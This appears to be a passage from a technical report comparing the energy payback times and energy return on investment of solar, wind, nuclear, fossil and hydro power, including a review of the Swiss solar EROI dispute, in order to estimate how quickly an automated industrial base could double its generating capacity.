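How much a published payback time of 1.2 years changes therefore depends on the mix of inputs. If every input was electricity, E makes up the whole numerator and the payback time stays at 1.2 years. If every input was heat that electricity must replace one for one, the payback time rises to 1.2 / 0.35, or 3.4 years. The mix of inputs in the table gives about 1.7 years.

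Solar panels fall near the lower end because most of the silicon production chain already runs on electricity. Switching from primary energy to delivered electricity raises the energy requirement by only 10% for the steps from the arc furnace to panel assembly, but more than doubles it for the glass. Glass and metal account for a larger share of the energy used to make cadmium telluride panels, a thin-film type that needs no silicon wafers, so the published payback times for these panels probably increase more in the conversion.

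The value of r is uncertain. It can be below 1 because fuel-fired furnaces lose a lot of heat up the chimney, and heat pumps can deliver several units of low-temperature heat for each unit of electricity. It is above 1 where the fuel is also an ingredient, as with the carbon in the arc furnace and the oil in the plastics. These need a chemical substitute, such as hydrogen made from water, and producing it takes more electrical energy than burning the fuel would have released. With r = 2 for these two inputs and 1 for everything else, the payback time is 0.90 years. With r = 0.5 throughout, it is 0.61 years.

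With full reinvestment and no delay, a fleet with a payback time of 0.79 years could double in about six and a half months. An industry could stay closer to the shorter payback time by continuing to burn coal and gas, but its growth would depend on the fuel supply as well as on the panels.

### What the published studies report

IEA PVPS has published two recent sets of payback times, both for a 3 kW system on a European roof. *Environmental life cycle assessment of electricity from PV systems* (Frischknecht), which uses 2021 data, reports 1.2 years for monocrystalline silicon, the kind used in nearly all panels today, and 0.9 years for cadmium telluride. Using 2023 data, Stucki and colleagues find 1.0 and 0.8 years. The improvement in silicon is real, because the fossil fuel needed for each kilowatt-hour of silicon solar power also fell by 13% over the same period.

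The improvement in cadmium telluride's payback time is doubtful, because its fossil fuel use barely changed between the two editions and its efficiency rose only from 18.2% to 18.4%. The payback time of a third type, made from copper, indium, gallium and selenium, fell from 1.3 to 1.2 years, even though the second edition had no new factory data for it because its last large manufacturer had stopped production. Rounding, or a small change in how the analysts converted electricity into fuel, probably explains both changes, so differences of a tenth of a year between editions mean little.

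Both editions report a "non-renewable" payback time, which compares the coal, oil, gas and uranium used to make the system with the amount that a mix of European fuel-burning and nuclear plants would need to generate the same electricity. Hydroelectric, wind and solar power used in the factories doesn't count as an input. That makes sense for measuring fuel depletion, but it understates the energy that limits growth, because a polysilicon plant that runs on a Chinese dam needs as many kilowatt-hours as one that runs on coal. If a third of the electricity used to make a system is renewable, a published payback of 1.0 years corresponds to about 1.9 years when measured in delivered electricity, compared with 1.4 years if none of it is renewable.

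A similar caution applies to Fraunhofer ISE's figures, which journalists quote most often. *Photovoltaics Report* (Philipps and Warmuth, 2026), the institute's regular survey of the solar industry, puts the payback time at approximately one year, depending on location. The 2025 edition gives 1.1 years for systems made in Europe and installed in the north of the continent, and 0.9 years for those installed in the south. Its maps are still based on panels with an efficiency of 19.9%. Raising the efficiency to 23.2% reduces the panel area needed per kilowatt by 14%, so one year is probably too long for a system built with current panels.

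The table of inputs also gives a shorter payback time. On a Central European roof that yields 1,000 kWh per kilowatt each year, it is 0.72 years in primary energy, compared with 1.0 in the 2023 data. In the 2023 data, each kilowatt-hour generated took 0.44 megajoules of fossil fuel, or about 3,600 kWh per kilowatt of panels over 30 years. The inputs in the table total only about 2,100 kWh of primary energy per kilowatt, partly because the table leaves out items such as the second inverter that a system needs after 15 years.

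But newer panels do seem to take much less energy to make. Stucki's 2026 presentation gives no payback time, but it reports emissions of 19.7 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per kilowatt-hour, down from 35.8 grams in the 2023 data. The figures are not fully comparable, because the new system is larger and the analysts used a different database for background materials. Even so, a 45% fall is hard to explain without a large saving in energy.

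Older studies found much longer payback times. A 2015 meta-analysis by Bhandari and colleagues, which adjusted studies from 2000 to 2013 to common assumptions, found averages from 1.0 years for cadmium telluride to 4.1 for monocrystalline silicon. It also found that panel types differed more in the energy used to make them than in efficiency, so manufacturing energy mostly determined their ranking. These are primary energy figures too, and they describe panels that nobody makes any more. A few studies still report far longer payback times for recent panels, mainly because they count more kinds of inputs.

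### How much location matters

For the same Chinese-made panel, Fraunhofer's 2021 estimates of energy payback time run from 0.44 years in India to 1.42 in Canada, as pv magazine reported. Differences in sunshine explain less than half of this threefold gap. In the 2026 inventory, a kilowatt of panels yields 1,625 kWh a year in India and 1,150 in Canada, a ratio of only 1.4.

Most of the remaining gap probably comes from converting to primary energy. Fraunhofer ISE says that a less efficient grid where the panel is installed shortens the payback time, because each kilowatt-hour of solar power replaces more fuel. India's grid burns a lot of coal in fairly inefficient power stations, while Canada gets most of its electricity from dams. The same panel is therefore credited with saving more primary energy per kilowatt-hour in India, but it could power more robots there only because of the extra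 sunshine.

Grid efficiency also matters where the panels are made. Fraunhofer estimates that panels made in Europe typically have a payback time 9.5% shorter than panels made in China, because European power stations use less fuel per kilowatt-hour. This difference can arise even between identical factories, but it disappears if payback time is calculated in delivered electricity.

Location affects the payback time and therefore the limit on growth. Dividing the 1,031 kWh in the table by each country's average yield gives a payback time of 0.59 years in South Africa, 0.63 in India, 0.90 in Canada, 1.10 in China and 1.36 in Norway. These are national averages over existing systems, many of them on poorly oriented roofs or in cloudy cities, and an automated base could pick the best desert sites. Moving from an average site to an excellent one would shorten the payback time by perhaps a quarter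 or a third. China installed 58.6% of the world's new silicon panels in 2024, so much of the present industry is growing at sites with well below average output.

### Why payback times have fallen

The largest change is that panels use less silicon. According to Fraunhofer ISE, the industry used about 16 grams of polysilicon per watt in 2004 and about 2 grams in 2024, a decline of almost 10% a year. At today's energy use per kilogram, making the polysilicon for a 2004 panel would take about 1,000 kWh of electricity per kilowatt of capacity, or more than nine months of the panel's output at the world average yield. Making the polysilicon for a current panel takes 125 kWh per kilowatt, or about five weeks of output.

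Several improvements combined to produce this fall, and their effects multiply. In the 2023 data, wafers were 160 micrometres thick and sawing wasted about another 60. In the 2026 inventory, wafers are 130 micrometres thick and sawing wastes 50, so each square metre takes 18% less silicon. Over the same interval, the efficiency of a typical panel rose from 20.9% to 23.2%, so each watt needs 10% less area. Together, the two changes reduce the silicon per watt by about 26%.

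Diamond-coated wires have made the cuts thinner, and manufacturers are now moving from steel to tungsten wires, which are stronger and can be made even thinner. Factories also reuse more of their scrap. In pv magazine's *IEA PVPS updates benchmark PV life cycle inventory with 83 factory assessments* (2026), Stucki names the larger share of recycled silicon in new ingots as a clear change since the previous inventory. The pieces that the saw trims from a round ingot are pure enough to melt again after crushing and cleaning, which together take only about a quarter of a kilowatt-hour of electricity per kilogram.

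A change in wafer chemistry made silicon scrap easier to recycle. Manufacturers add traces of another element to silicon to control how it conducts electricity. Older wafers used boron and gallium, and residues of these in recycled scrap made the next crystal uneven. Newer wafers use phosphorus or antimony, which is easier to control. Fraunhofer also credits the recycling of silicon sawdust, but IEA PVPS reports that very little of it returns to solar silicon because sawing leaves it too impure.

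A more efficient panel needs less area per kilowatt, and so less glass, plastic, framing and mounting. Philipps and Warmuth report that the efficiency of commercial silicon panels has risen from about 17% to just under 25% in ten years, which cuts the area needed per kilowatt by about a third. Manufacturers have also changed the materials. A current panel with glass on both sides has about 1.8 kg more glass per square metre than the older design with a plastic back sheet, but about 0.4 kg less aluminium and 0.5 kg less plastic. With the round values used earlier, this change saves about 16 kWh per square metre.

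Some figures have worsened. The 2026 inventory raises the figure for electricity used to make raw silicon from 11 to 12 kWh per kilogram, and Frischknecht reports that polysilicon production needed more heat in the 2021 data than in the 2018 data. Some of these increases may reflect better measurement rather than less efficient factories. The growing share of cells and wafers made in China and the rest of Asia also raised the environmental impact per panel in both editions.

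Silicon offers less room for further savings than it used to. In the table, raw silicon, polysilicon, ingots and wafers together account for about a fifth of the total in delivered electricity. Glass, frame and plastics account for a third, and the inverter, mounting and cables for more than a third. Halving the thickness of the wafers would shorten the payback time only slightly. A frame made of recycled aluminium would shorten it by about 10%, because recycled aluminium takes roughly a tenth of the energy of new metal.

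### How much each doubling of production saves

Fraunhofer ISE estimates that, over 24 years, the energy payback time fell by 12.8% each time cumulative production doubled. The estimate uses several published studies of monocrystalline rooftop systems, adjusted to the same sunlight, losses and grid efficiency so that differences in location are not mistaken for technical progress. Panel prices fell about twice as fast, by 25.7% per doubling over 44 years. Prices can also fall because of cheaper labour, larger factories and thinner profit margins, none of which necessarily saves energy.

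Installed solar capacity worldwide has grown by about 27% a year over the past decade, doubling roughly every three years. At that pace, a 12.8% saving per doubling shortens the payback time by 4% to 5% a year. The 13% fall in fossil fuel use between the 2021 and 2023 data was somewhat faster. Halving the payback time would take about five more doublings, from roughly 2 terawatts of installed panels to about 70.

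Past savings per doubling are a weak guide to an automated base, which would double much faster than the solar industry has. If each doubling shortened the payback time by 12.8%, each would also take 12.8% less time than the one before. Starting from a payback time of 0.79 years and reinvesting all output, an unlimited number of doublings would then fit into a little over four years, which is impossible. The saving per doubling must eventually shrink, because melting glass and smelting aluminium take a minimum amount of energy per kilogram and a panel cannot convert more sunlight than reaches it. Engineers also need time to learn from one generation of factories before they design the next, and they would have very little if the fleet doubled every few months.

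## Payback times of wind turbines, nuclear plants and fuel-burning plants

Wind turbines have about the same energy payback time as solar panels. Nuclear reactors and fuel-burning plants have payback times of weeks, but they take years to build and draw on limited stocks of fuel.

### Wind turbines

Most of the recent figures for wind come from the companies that sell the turbines. The most detailed study is by Martinez Aguado and Garrett (2025), two employees of the Danish manufacturer Vestas. In *Life Cycle Assessment of electricity production*, they found a payback time of 6.1 months for an onshore plant of 22 turbines, each rated at 4.5 megawatts, at a site with an average wind speed of 7.9 metres per second. An outside reviewer approved the method but did not check the individual datasets.

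Figures for other onshore turbines are similar. Vestas gives 6.5 months for a model with a 162-metre rotor on a 149-metre tower, in wind of 7.4 metres per second. According to evwind's *Two new life cycle analyzes of the Delta4000 wind turbine*, the manufacturer Nordex reports 5.0 to 7.7 months for its onshore turbines. The peer-reviewed *Life cycle assessment of onshore and offshore wind energy* (Bonou, Laurent and Olsen, 2016) found payback times under a year for four European plants, two on land and two at sea, with turbines of 2.3 to 6 megawatts. Its data came from Siemens, so it is only partly an independent check on manufacturers' figures.

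The 6.1 months compares the fuel needed to make the plant with the electricity it delivers. Martinez Aguado and Garrett also give a payback time in primary energy equivalent, which is 2 to 3 months on the American and Brazilian grids. They prefer the longer figure because it doesn't depend on which grid the plant joins. It is also the better figure for an automated base, though it may be slightly too long because it counts the electricity used in factories as the fuel burned to generate it. Steel could also take less energy than it does now, since a tonne takes nearly 6 MWh of mostly coal energy to make in a blast furnace but about 3.5 MWh of electricity with hydrogen from water.

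The published figure understates the payback time for a growing fleet for two reasons. First, it includes a credit of about 25% for metal that will be recycled when the plant closes. That metal arrives after 20 years, too late to help a fleet that doubles every year or two. Without the credit, the payback time is about 8 months. Second, recycled material makes up about 36% of the weight of a new turbine. A fast-growing base would have little scrap to draw on, so it would need more energy to make steel from ore.

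The payback time also depends on the site. The Vestas turbines each generate 22,032 MWh a year, a capacity factor (average output as a share of rated output) of 56%. New onshore turbines average roughly 35% worldwide. At 35%, the payback time would be about 13 months without the recycling credit, although manufacturers fit larger rotors for calmer sites, which recovers some of the lost output.

Steel accounts for much of the energy. In the Vestas plant, the tower takes 28% of the non-renewable energy, the blades 20%, the nacelle (the housing for the generator) 11% and the foundation 9%. Concrete is 71% of the plant's weight, but making it takes only about 0.2 kWh per kilogram, compared with about 7 for steel. A taller tower needs more steel but reaches faster wind, and the extra energy it captures usually outweighs the energy used to make the extra steel, because the power in the wind rises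 with the cube of its speed.

Offshore wind is stronger and steadier, but offshore turbines need larger foundations and cables. Bonou and colleagues found that offshore plants had a greater environmental impact per kilowatt-hour than onshore ones. The figures for the newest machines are harder to trust. Siemens Gamesa's *Electricity from a European offshore wind power plant* (2026) covers eighty 15-megawatt turbines at a very windy site, with a capacity factor of 52%. Its energy totals imply a payback time of about 4 months, but they don't fit the emissions it reports. It gives 7.0 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent and 0.044 megajoules of non-renewable energy per kilowatt-hour. That is 160 grams per megajoule, while burning coal releases about 95. Cement and leaking gases could explain some of the gap, but probably not most of it. If the plant used as much energy per gram of emissions as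 the Vestas onshore plant, its payback time would be about 10 months. France Energies Marines' *Life cycle assessment of offshore wind farms* (2025), an expert bulletin, describes knowledge in this area as still limited because supply chain data are hard to get.

Wind payback times do not seem to be falling much any more. Windtech International's *Life cycle assessment of wind turbines* describes a 2004 Vestas study that found an energy payback time of 6.8 months for a 3-megawatt offshore turbine, about 2.2 months less than for the company's 2-megawatt model. Twenty years later, Vestas's figures for onshore turbines are only slightly lower, though onshore and offshore turbines are not strictly comparable. Solar payback times fell by much more over the same period.

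A likely reason is that larger turbines don't automatically save material. If engineers simply scale up a turbine, its weight grows with the cube of its size while the area its blades sweep grows only with the square, so better design and taller towers have to make up the difference. Nordex reports climate impacts 15% and 58% lower than for an earlier model, but it credits part of the improvement to longer lifetimes, which do not shorten the payback time.

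### Nuclear plants

Building a nuclear plant takes little energy compared with the electricity it produces. A typical 1970s plant rated at 1 gigawatt contains about 40,000 tonnes of steel and 190,000 cubic metres of concrete, which take roughly 0.4 terawatt-hours (TWh) to make. Machining, cabling and site work might double that to 0.8 TWh. The plant generates about 7.9 TWh a year if it runs 90% of the time, so its energy payback time is 0.1 years, or about five weeks. The Japanese data that Kessides and Wade used give almost the same figure, 0.11 years.

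Making the reactor's fuel also takes energy. Only 0.7% of natural uranium is the isotope that sustains the reaction, and most reactors need fuel with 4% to 5%, so enrichment plants concentrate it. The older method, gaseous diffusion, pumps a uranium gas through porous barriers and uses about 2,400 kWh per unit of separation work. Centrifuges, which spin the gas, use about 50 kWh. Enriching a year's fuel for the 1-gigawatt plant therefore takes about 330 gigawatt-hours (GWh) by diffusion, or 4% of the plant's annual output, and about 7 GWh by centrifuge, or 0.1%.

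Enriching a nuclear plant's fuel over a 60-year life would use about 20 TWh by diffusion, about 25 times the energy used to build the plant. Centrifuges would use 0.4 TWh, about half the construction energy. The last large diffusion plant closed in 2013, so studies that assume diffusion no longer reflect how uranium is enriched.

In calculating growth, most of this energy counts as a running input, but the first load of fuel has to be ready before the reactor starts. Enriching that load by centrifuge takes about 11 GWh, which adds just over 1% to the upfront energy. Enriching it by diffusion would take about 550 GWh and raise the upfront energy by two-thirds.

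With a payback time of 0.1 years and no delay, reactors could double in number every 25 days. But Chinese builders usually take five or six years to build a reactor, and the third unit at Vogtle in the US state of Georgia took ten. Under the delay formula, g × T × e^(gD) = 1, a five-year delay cuts the growth rate from 10 per year to 0.57 and raises the doubling time to 15 months. A ten-year delay raises it to 25 months.

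With a construction time of five years, improving the payback time has little effect. Halving it to 0.05 years shortens the doubling time from 15 months to 12, while halving the construction time to two and a half years shortens it to 9. For the same reason, errors in the rough estimate of construction energy have little effect on the doubling time. If the true figure were three times as high, perhaps because newer designs have thicker containment buildings, the doubling time would be 20 months.

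If the builders spend the energy evenly instead of all on the first day, the doubling time is 11 months with a five-year construction time and 18 months with a ten-year one. Actual spending probably falls between these two patterns, since builders pour much of the concrete early. With even spending over five years, each reactor under construction would use only a fiftieth of a working reactor's output, so the fleet could power fifty building sites for every reactor in operation. Few societies would have enough cranes and forges to build that many reactors at once.

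Forging presses would probably run short first. The steel vessel that holds the reactor core needs very large forgings, which only a handful of presses in the world can make. An automated base could build more presses, or smaller reactors that don't need them. Factory-built reactors might also take much less than five years to build.

Uranium would run short later. A 1-gigawatt reactor needs about 390 tonnes of natural uranium for its first load of fuel and 180 tonnes a year after that. Known resources are about 8 million tonnes. A fleet of 10 terawatts is fewer than five doublings from today's 0.4 terawatts. Its first fuel loads would use nearly half of the known uranium, and it would use the rest in little more than two years. Breeder reactors, which make new fuel as they run, or uranium from seawater would relax this limit.

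### Gas, coal and oil

A gas or coal plant converts fuel that already exists into electricity, so it needs little equipment per unit of output. A modern gas plant contains about 30 tonnes of steel per megawatt. If making its materials and machinery takes about 500 MWh per megawatt, and each megawatt generates 7,400 MWh a year, the plant generates that much energy in less than four weeks.

Wells have even shorter energy payback times. An American shale gas well might take 10 GWh to drill, line with steel and fracture, and yield 600 GWh of gas in its first year. If a power plant turns 55% of that gas into electricity, the well's payback time is about 11 days. Its output then drops quickly, often by more than half within a year, so an industry has to keep drilling to maintain production. This decline matters less in a fleet that doubles within a year, because most of its wells are new.

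These calculations don't count the energy in the fuel itself as an input, just as solar calculations don't count sunlight. If they did, no fuel-burning plant could ever pay back its energy, because it always burns more than it delivers. The only running input is the energy used to extract and move the fuel, though in Kessides and Wade's coal data this is about forty times the energy used in construction.

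Energy payback therefore allows the number of fuel-burning plants to grow very fast. A gas plant and its wells together have a payback time of about 0.1 years. If a plant takes two years to build, the fleet could double in about 8 months. If only 20% of output is reinvested, doubling would take 14 months, close to the 1.1 years that Kessides and Wade calculated for oil and gas.

The limit holds only while the fuel lasts. Proven reserves of coal, oil and gas would last about 85 years at today's rate of use, but only about six if use doubled every year. Carbon dioxide would become a problem sooner. The world emits about 38 billion tonnes a year from fossil fuels, and roughly 1,000 billion more would probably warm the planet by 2°C above pre-industrial levels. If emissions doubled every year, they would reach that total in a little over four years. An automated base that started at 1% of world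 fuel use could double six or seven times before it used as much as the rest of the world, so it could use gas to build its first solar factories without facing these limits.

### Hydropower

Hydroelectric dams need a lot of concrete, but they soon generate as much energy as their materials took to make. The Three Gorges Dam in China contains about 27 million cubic metres of concrete and 460,000 tonnes of steel, which took roughly 18 TWh to make. It generates nearly 100 TWh a year, so it produces that much in a little over two months. Smaller dams on less powerful rivers take longer, perhaps half a year or more. Dams are also slow to build, and Three Gorges produced its first power nine years after work began. Growth is limited by the scarcity of suitable rivers. The world could probably generate about 15,000 TWh of hydropower a year and already generates about 4,500, which leaves fewer than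 two doublings.

### Comparing the sources

The table below applies the delay formula to each source, assuming that all output is reinvested and all energy is used at the start of the delay. The delays are rough estimates for today's building methods. The solar row uses the payback time at the world average yield and a delay of half a year between the furnace and first power.

Nuclear power repays the energy used to build it about eight times as fast as solar but doubles more slowly. Gas grows fastest at first, though carbon dioxide would stop it after a few years of doubling on a world scale. Wind is close to solar but has less room to grow. Very large wind farms deliver only about one watt per square metre of land, because each row of turbines slows the wind for the next, while solar panels at a sunny site deliver more than 30 watts per square metre of panel. Covering a tenth of the world's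 land with wind farms would yield about 15 terawatts, some fifty times what wind produces today, and yearly doubling would reach that limit in under six years.

| Source | Payback time, delivered electricity (years) | Delay (years) | Shortest doubling time (months) | First physical limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | 0.8 | 0.5 | 10 | Land, much later than the others |
| Onshore wind, very windy site | 0.7 | 1 | 12 | Windy sites |
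| Onshore wind, average site | 1.1 | 1 | 16 | Windy sites |
| Offshore wind | 0.85 | 2 | 18 | Shallow, windy seas |
| Nuclear, five-year construction | 0.1 | 5 | 15 | Large forgings, then uranium |
| Nuclear, ten-year construction | 0.1 | 10 | 25 | Large forgings, then uranium |
| Gas, with wells | 0.1 | 2 | 8 | Carbon dioxide, then fuel |
| Coal | 0.15 | 4 | 14 | Carbon dioxide, then fuel |
| Hydropower | 0.5 | 7 | 30 | River sites |

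## Deciding which energy costs to count

Ferroni and Hopkirk (2016), in *Energy Return on Energy Invested (ERoEI) for photovoltaic solar systems*, calculated that solar panels in Switzerland return only 0.82 units of energy for each unit invested in them. Within a year, 22 researchers replied that the true figure was between 7 and 10. Both groups studied the same country and assumed that panels last 25 years. If the lower figure were right, a fleet of Swiss panels would not produce enough energy to replace itself, let alone grow.

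Gaps like this come partly from the system boundary, which defines the energy inputs an analyst counts for a generator. Old data and counting errors explain much of the rest. A boundary that suits one purpose can be wrong for another, so estimating a growth limit requires its own boundary.

### Spanish solar plants and money turned into energy

Pedro Prieto, who built several solar plants in Spain and ran their finances, and the ecologist Charles Hall published *Spain's Photovoltaic Revolution* in 2013. Most studies count the energy used for the panels, mounting and electrical equipment. Prieto and Hall added more than 20 other things that a real plant had needed, including the access road, power line, security fence, panel washing and trade fairs. For many of these they knew the cost in euros but not the energy used, so they multiplied the cost by the energy that the Spanish economy uses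 per euro of output. According to Bountiful Energy, the extra items came to 0.22 kWh for every kilowatt-hour the plant generated.

The resulting EROI was between 2 and 3, but accounts of the book disagree on the figure and what it includes. Ferroni and Hopkirk give 2.45 and take it to include labour and financing. Bountiful Energy gives 3.0, with salaries included. Alice Friedemann, in Energy Skeptic's *Negative energy return of solar PV in Northern Europe*, gives 2.6 and says Prieto and Hall deliberately left labour out. With any of these figures, the extra items make up more than half of the energy counted as the plant's input. Without them, an EROI of 3.0 would rise to about 9 and one of 2.45 to about 5.

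Bountiful Energy repeated the calculation with newer costs. It used a price of 5 cents per kilowatt-hour for American solar power and assumed that half of this pays for interest and for energy that the standard method already counts. The American economy uses 1.48 kWh per dollar, so the other 2.5 cents represents 0.037 kWh per kilowatt-hour generated, a sixth of the Spanish figure. Adding the standard inputs of 0.071 kWh gives an EROI of 9.3.

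No evidence supports the assumption about half of the price, but counting the whole 5 cents would still give an EROI of 6.9. Bountiful Energy attributes most of the improvement to size. The Spanish plant had a capacity of 1 megawatt, while many newer ones have 200, and a plant 200 times as large does not need 200 access roads. This argument is convincing for roads but less so for some other items. For example, the blog says that newer plants usually have no fence, which seems doubtful.

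Any method that converts money into energy can count the same energy twice. An economy's average energy use per euro includes the energy used to make steel, glass and aluminium. An analyst who adds up the energy used to make a plant's materials and then multiplies the plant's full price by that average counts some of the materials' energy again. The method also assigns as much energy to a euro spent on a lawyer as to a euro spent on cement.

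### The Swiss dispute, item by item

Ferroni and Hopkirk converted every cost to electricity per square metre of panel, counting fuel at 38% of its heat content. The table compares their figures with those of Raugei, Sgouridis and colleagues (2017), a group of 22 researchers who replied under the same title, *Energy Return on Energy Invested (ERoEI) for photovoltaic solar systems*. The last column shows how changing each item on its own would affect the original EROI.

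| Energy per square metre over 25 years (kWh) | Ferroni and Hopkirk | Raugei and colleagues | EROI if only this item changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 2,203 | 2,827 | 1.06 |
| Making the system | 1,300 | 290 | 1.33 |
| Faulty equipment | 90 | 3–20 | 0.85 |
| Storage and grid | 349 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Labour, financing and taxes | 925 | 54–100 | 1.20–1.23 |
| Resulting EROI | 0.82 | 6.9–8.1 | |

Changing any one of three figures (output, manufacturing energy, or labour and financing) raises the EROI above 1, so the claim that solar panels lose energy depends on all three original figures.

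The manufacturing energy is the weakest of them. Ferroni and Hopkirk based their 1,300 kWh on seven studies from 1998 to 2014, including a presentation by Ferroni and a student's thesis. One of the seven assumed that wafers were 350 micrometres thick and that sawing wasted another 300 micrometres, which comes to about 16 grams of silicon per watt. By 2013 the industry was using less than 6 grams. Raugei and colleagues calculate that correcting for this difference alone removes 416 kWh. Ferroni and Hopkirk also cite a review of 28 studies with a median of 585 kWh, less than half their own figure. Using that median would have given an EROI of 1.13. Both sides' figures are now out of date, because current factory data imply roughly 170 kWh per square metre in the same units.

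Ferroni and Hopkirk counted some losses twice in their output figure. They started from 106 kWh per square metre a year, the average measured output of Swiss systems over ten years. They subtracted 5% for time out of service, although the measured output already reflected it, and 1% a year for ageing. Raugei and colleagues also object to the ten-year average, because the efficiency of the installed panels rose from 12% to 16% over that time. They fitted a trend to the yearly data, which gives 120 kWh, and allowed 0.5% a year for ageing.

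Ferroni and Hopkirk used a lifetime of 25 years but thought 17 more realistic. They inferred a life of 17 to 18 years from the 7,637 tonnes of scrapped panels that Germany had processed by the end of 2015, which was about the weight of all the panels it had installed by 1998. The inference fails because the scrap includes new panels that broke in transport or during installation. Germany had roughly 40,000 megawatts of panels by 2015, which would weigh more than 5 million tonnes at their ratio of weight to capacity, so the scrap was little more than 0.1% of the total. Using 17 years instead of 25 would lower an EROI by about a third but barely change a short doubling time.

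Ferroni and Hopkirk calculate the energy for labour from 1,175 francs per square metre, which covers project management, installation, dismantling and 25 years of operation and insurance. At 0.43 kWh per franc, this is 505 kWh. Financing adds 420 kWh, from about 850 francs of interest at 5% and 127 francs of tax. Raugei and colleagues used almost the same energy per franc, so the roughly tenfold gap between the two estimates comes from the number of francs counted, about 2,150 per square metre compared with 130 to 240. Ferroni and Hopkirk assumed from personal experience that a system costs 6,000 francs per kilowatt, while a Swiss survey reported 2,800 for homes and the German average was about 1,400. Raugei and colleagues also count fewer kinds of cost and leave out interest.

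They argue that wages distribute society's surplus energy rather than use it up at the building site, and that a charge for capital counts the energy in the materials twice. The objection to the capital charge is only partly fair, because Ferroni and Hopkirk subtracted repayment of the principal and counted only interest and taxes. But interest moves spending power from a borrower to a lender, and uses energy only when the lender buys something with it. Leaving out either labour or financing would bring the EROI close to 1, the threshold in dispute. It would be 1.02 without labour, or 0.98 without financing and taxes.

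The estimate for storage and the grid assumes that a quarter of the output passes through pumped storage, which uses surplus power to lift water into a reservoir and later recovers most of the energy through turbines. Storage losses account for 149 kWh, building the reservoirs for 100, backup gas turbines for 25, copper for the grid for 25 and running a smarter grid for 50. Raugei and colleagues leave all of this out, arguing that no grid-connected Swiss solar plant had needed a battery and that the country's dams could provide flexibility. They also consider a quarter too high, and cite a German study in which only 8% of electricity passes through storage in a system with 87% renewable power. At 8%, the losses would fall from 149 kWh to 48. The copper and the smarter grid together account for only 75 kWh out of 2,664.

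The EROI estimate of 7 to 8 includes labour but not storage, so it doesn't describe a solar system that works alone. Adding the full 349 kWh to the same calculation gives an EROI of about 4.

Ferroni, Guekos and Hopkirk stood by the original conclusion in *Further considerations to* (2017) and criticised weak points in the rebuttal. Friedemann had removed the 2016 paper from her blog after heavy criticism, but she restored it and directs readers to the 2017 reply. Keeping the EROI below 1 would require defending all three of the large energy charges, and the manufacturing figure looks indefensible.

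Arvesen and Hertwich (2015), in *More caution is needed when using life cycle assessment*, warn that analysts can also put energy flows in the wrong category when they calculate an EROI from database figures. For example, the usual database total for coal power includes the coal that the plant burns, which an EROI leaves out. Arvesen and Hertwich add that inconsistent assumptions about the heat content of fuels have misled some analysts.

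### Charging storage to wind and solar

The storage a generator needs depends on the weather, and the largest energy deduction for storage in this literature assumes German weather. It comes from Weißbach, Ruprecht and colleagues (2013), who argue in *Energy intensities, EROIs, and energy payback times of electricity generating power plants* that electricity is usable only if it arrives when customers want it. They consider it unacceptable for a rich economy to adapt its demand to the weather, so they count the energy used to build storage and extra capacity against wind and solar plants. Naam (2015), in *What's the EROI of Solar?*, reports that this cuts their EROI for solar from 4 to 1.6 and for wind from 16 to 3.9.

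Weißbach and colleagues counted the energy needed to build storage for ten days of each wind or solar plant's average output. Their model reservoir takes 30,000 terajoules to build, holds 52 terajoules and lasts 100 years, so each unit of storage capacity takes 5.77 units of energy a year. Ten days is 0.027 of a year, so storage takes 0.158 units of energy for every unit of electricity the plant generates. They then doubled the energy input for solar plants, and raised it by half for wind plants, to account for the extra capacity that covers the weak seasons.

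Counting extra generating capacity and storage affects wind and solar differently. A solar plant with an EROI of 4 uses 0.25 units of energy per unit of output. Doubling the panels raises this to 0.5 and storage raises it to 0.66, so the extra panels lower the EROI more than the reservoir does. A wind plant starts at 0.063 and rises to 0.094 with the extra turbines and 0.25 with storage, so the reservoir has the larger effect. The totals give EROIs of 1.5 for solar and 4.0 for wind, close to the published figures.

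The ten days of storage fall between the 30 in a German scenario and the 6 in a European one, though the average of those two is 18. Both scenarios pair the storage with 30% overcapacity, much less than the 100% that Weißbach and colleagues count against solar. Naam calls some of the assumptions "rather extreme". In *Rebuttal*, Raugei, Carbajales-Dale and colleagues (2015) describe the energy counted for storage as a theoretical ceiling, because wind often blows when the sun is weak and a mix of the two needs less storage than either alone. They also point out that nuclear plants, which run at a steady rate, would need storage too if they had to follow household demand by themselves, yet Weißbach and colleagues count none for them.

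Other estimates for solar are much higher. The economist John Quiggin, in *Energy return* (2021), puts the EROI of solar with battery backup at 10 or more. That is at least six times the 1.6 of Weißbach and colleagues, probably in large part because the two estimates assume different amounts of storage.

The energy counted for storage should be much larger in a growth calculation than in an EROI. Weißbach and colleagues spread the energy used to build the reservoir over 100 years, but a growing fleet has to supply it at the start. Each unit of storage capacity takes 577 units of energy to build, so ten days of storage takes 5,770 days of the plant's output, or almost 16 years. A fleet that had to build such reservoirs could not double in less than about 11 years, even if its panels took no energy to make. Twelve hours of storage would take 0.8 years of output, about as much as the panels.

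Needing the energy at the start can also reverse the ranking of storage technologies. Suppose a battery takes 200 kWh to make for each kilowatt-hour it holds and lasts 15 years. Averaged over its life, that is 13 kWh a year, more than twice as much as the reservoir. But the battery takes only about a third as much energy to build, so a fleet with batteries could grow much faster.

### Which costs limit growth

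The energy invested in storage should count for an automated base that runs on its own panels, because the base has no other grid to draw on. Raugei and colleagues object that counting storage for solar changes the question from how much energy a panel adds to an existing grid to whether panels could supply a whole society alone. That is a good reason to leave storage out when comparing power plants on today's grid, but the second question is the relevant one for the automated base.

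Bountiful Energy proposes that growth calculations count only the minimum energy needed to make another copy of the generator. The roads needed to install panels count, but the rest of the transport network and the living standards of rich countries do not, because they can come after the growth. For an oil well, the energy used in refining counts as a running input, since drilling rigs need diesel. Coal burned underground to drive gasification doesn't count, since nobody has to mine it.

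In practice, an input's energy cost should count if a fleet twice as large would need twice as much of that input, and would need it before doubling. Wages and commuting fail this test in a base without human workers. So do fences and trade fairs, at least for energy purposes. Bountiful Energy's *six errors in eroei calculations* (2015) argues that studies should credit solar with the energy recovered by recycling aluminium frames. That credit is reasonable in an EROI, but a calculation of the growth limit should leave it out, along with any credit for scrap from old wind turbines.

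The energy total also excludes interest. Lenders charge interest partly because they have to wait for their money, and the growth formula already includes that wait as a delay. Counting interest as an energy input would count the wait twice.

The energy used to build access roads should be counted, but the amount per kilowatt of capacity depends on the size of the plant. If quarrying, hauling and spreading gravel takes 30 kWh per tonne, a kilometre of road six metres wide and 30 centimetres deep needs about 3,600 tonnes of gravel and 108,000 kWh. For a 1-megawatt plant, that is 108 kWh per kilowatt, or about a month of output. A 200-megawatt plant with ten kilometres of road needs only about 5 kWh per kilowatt.

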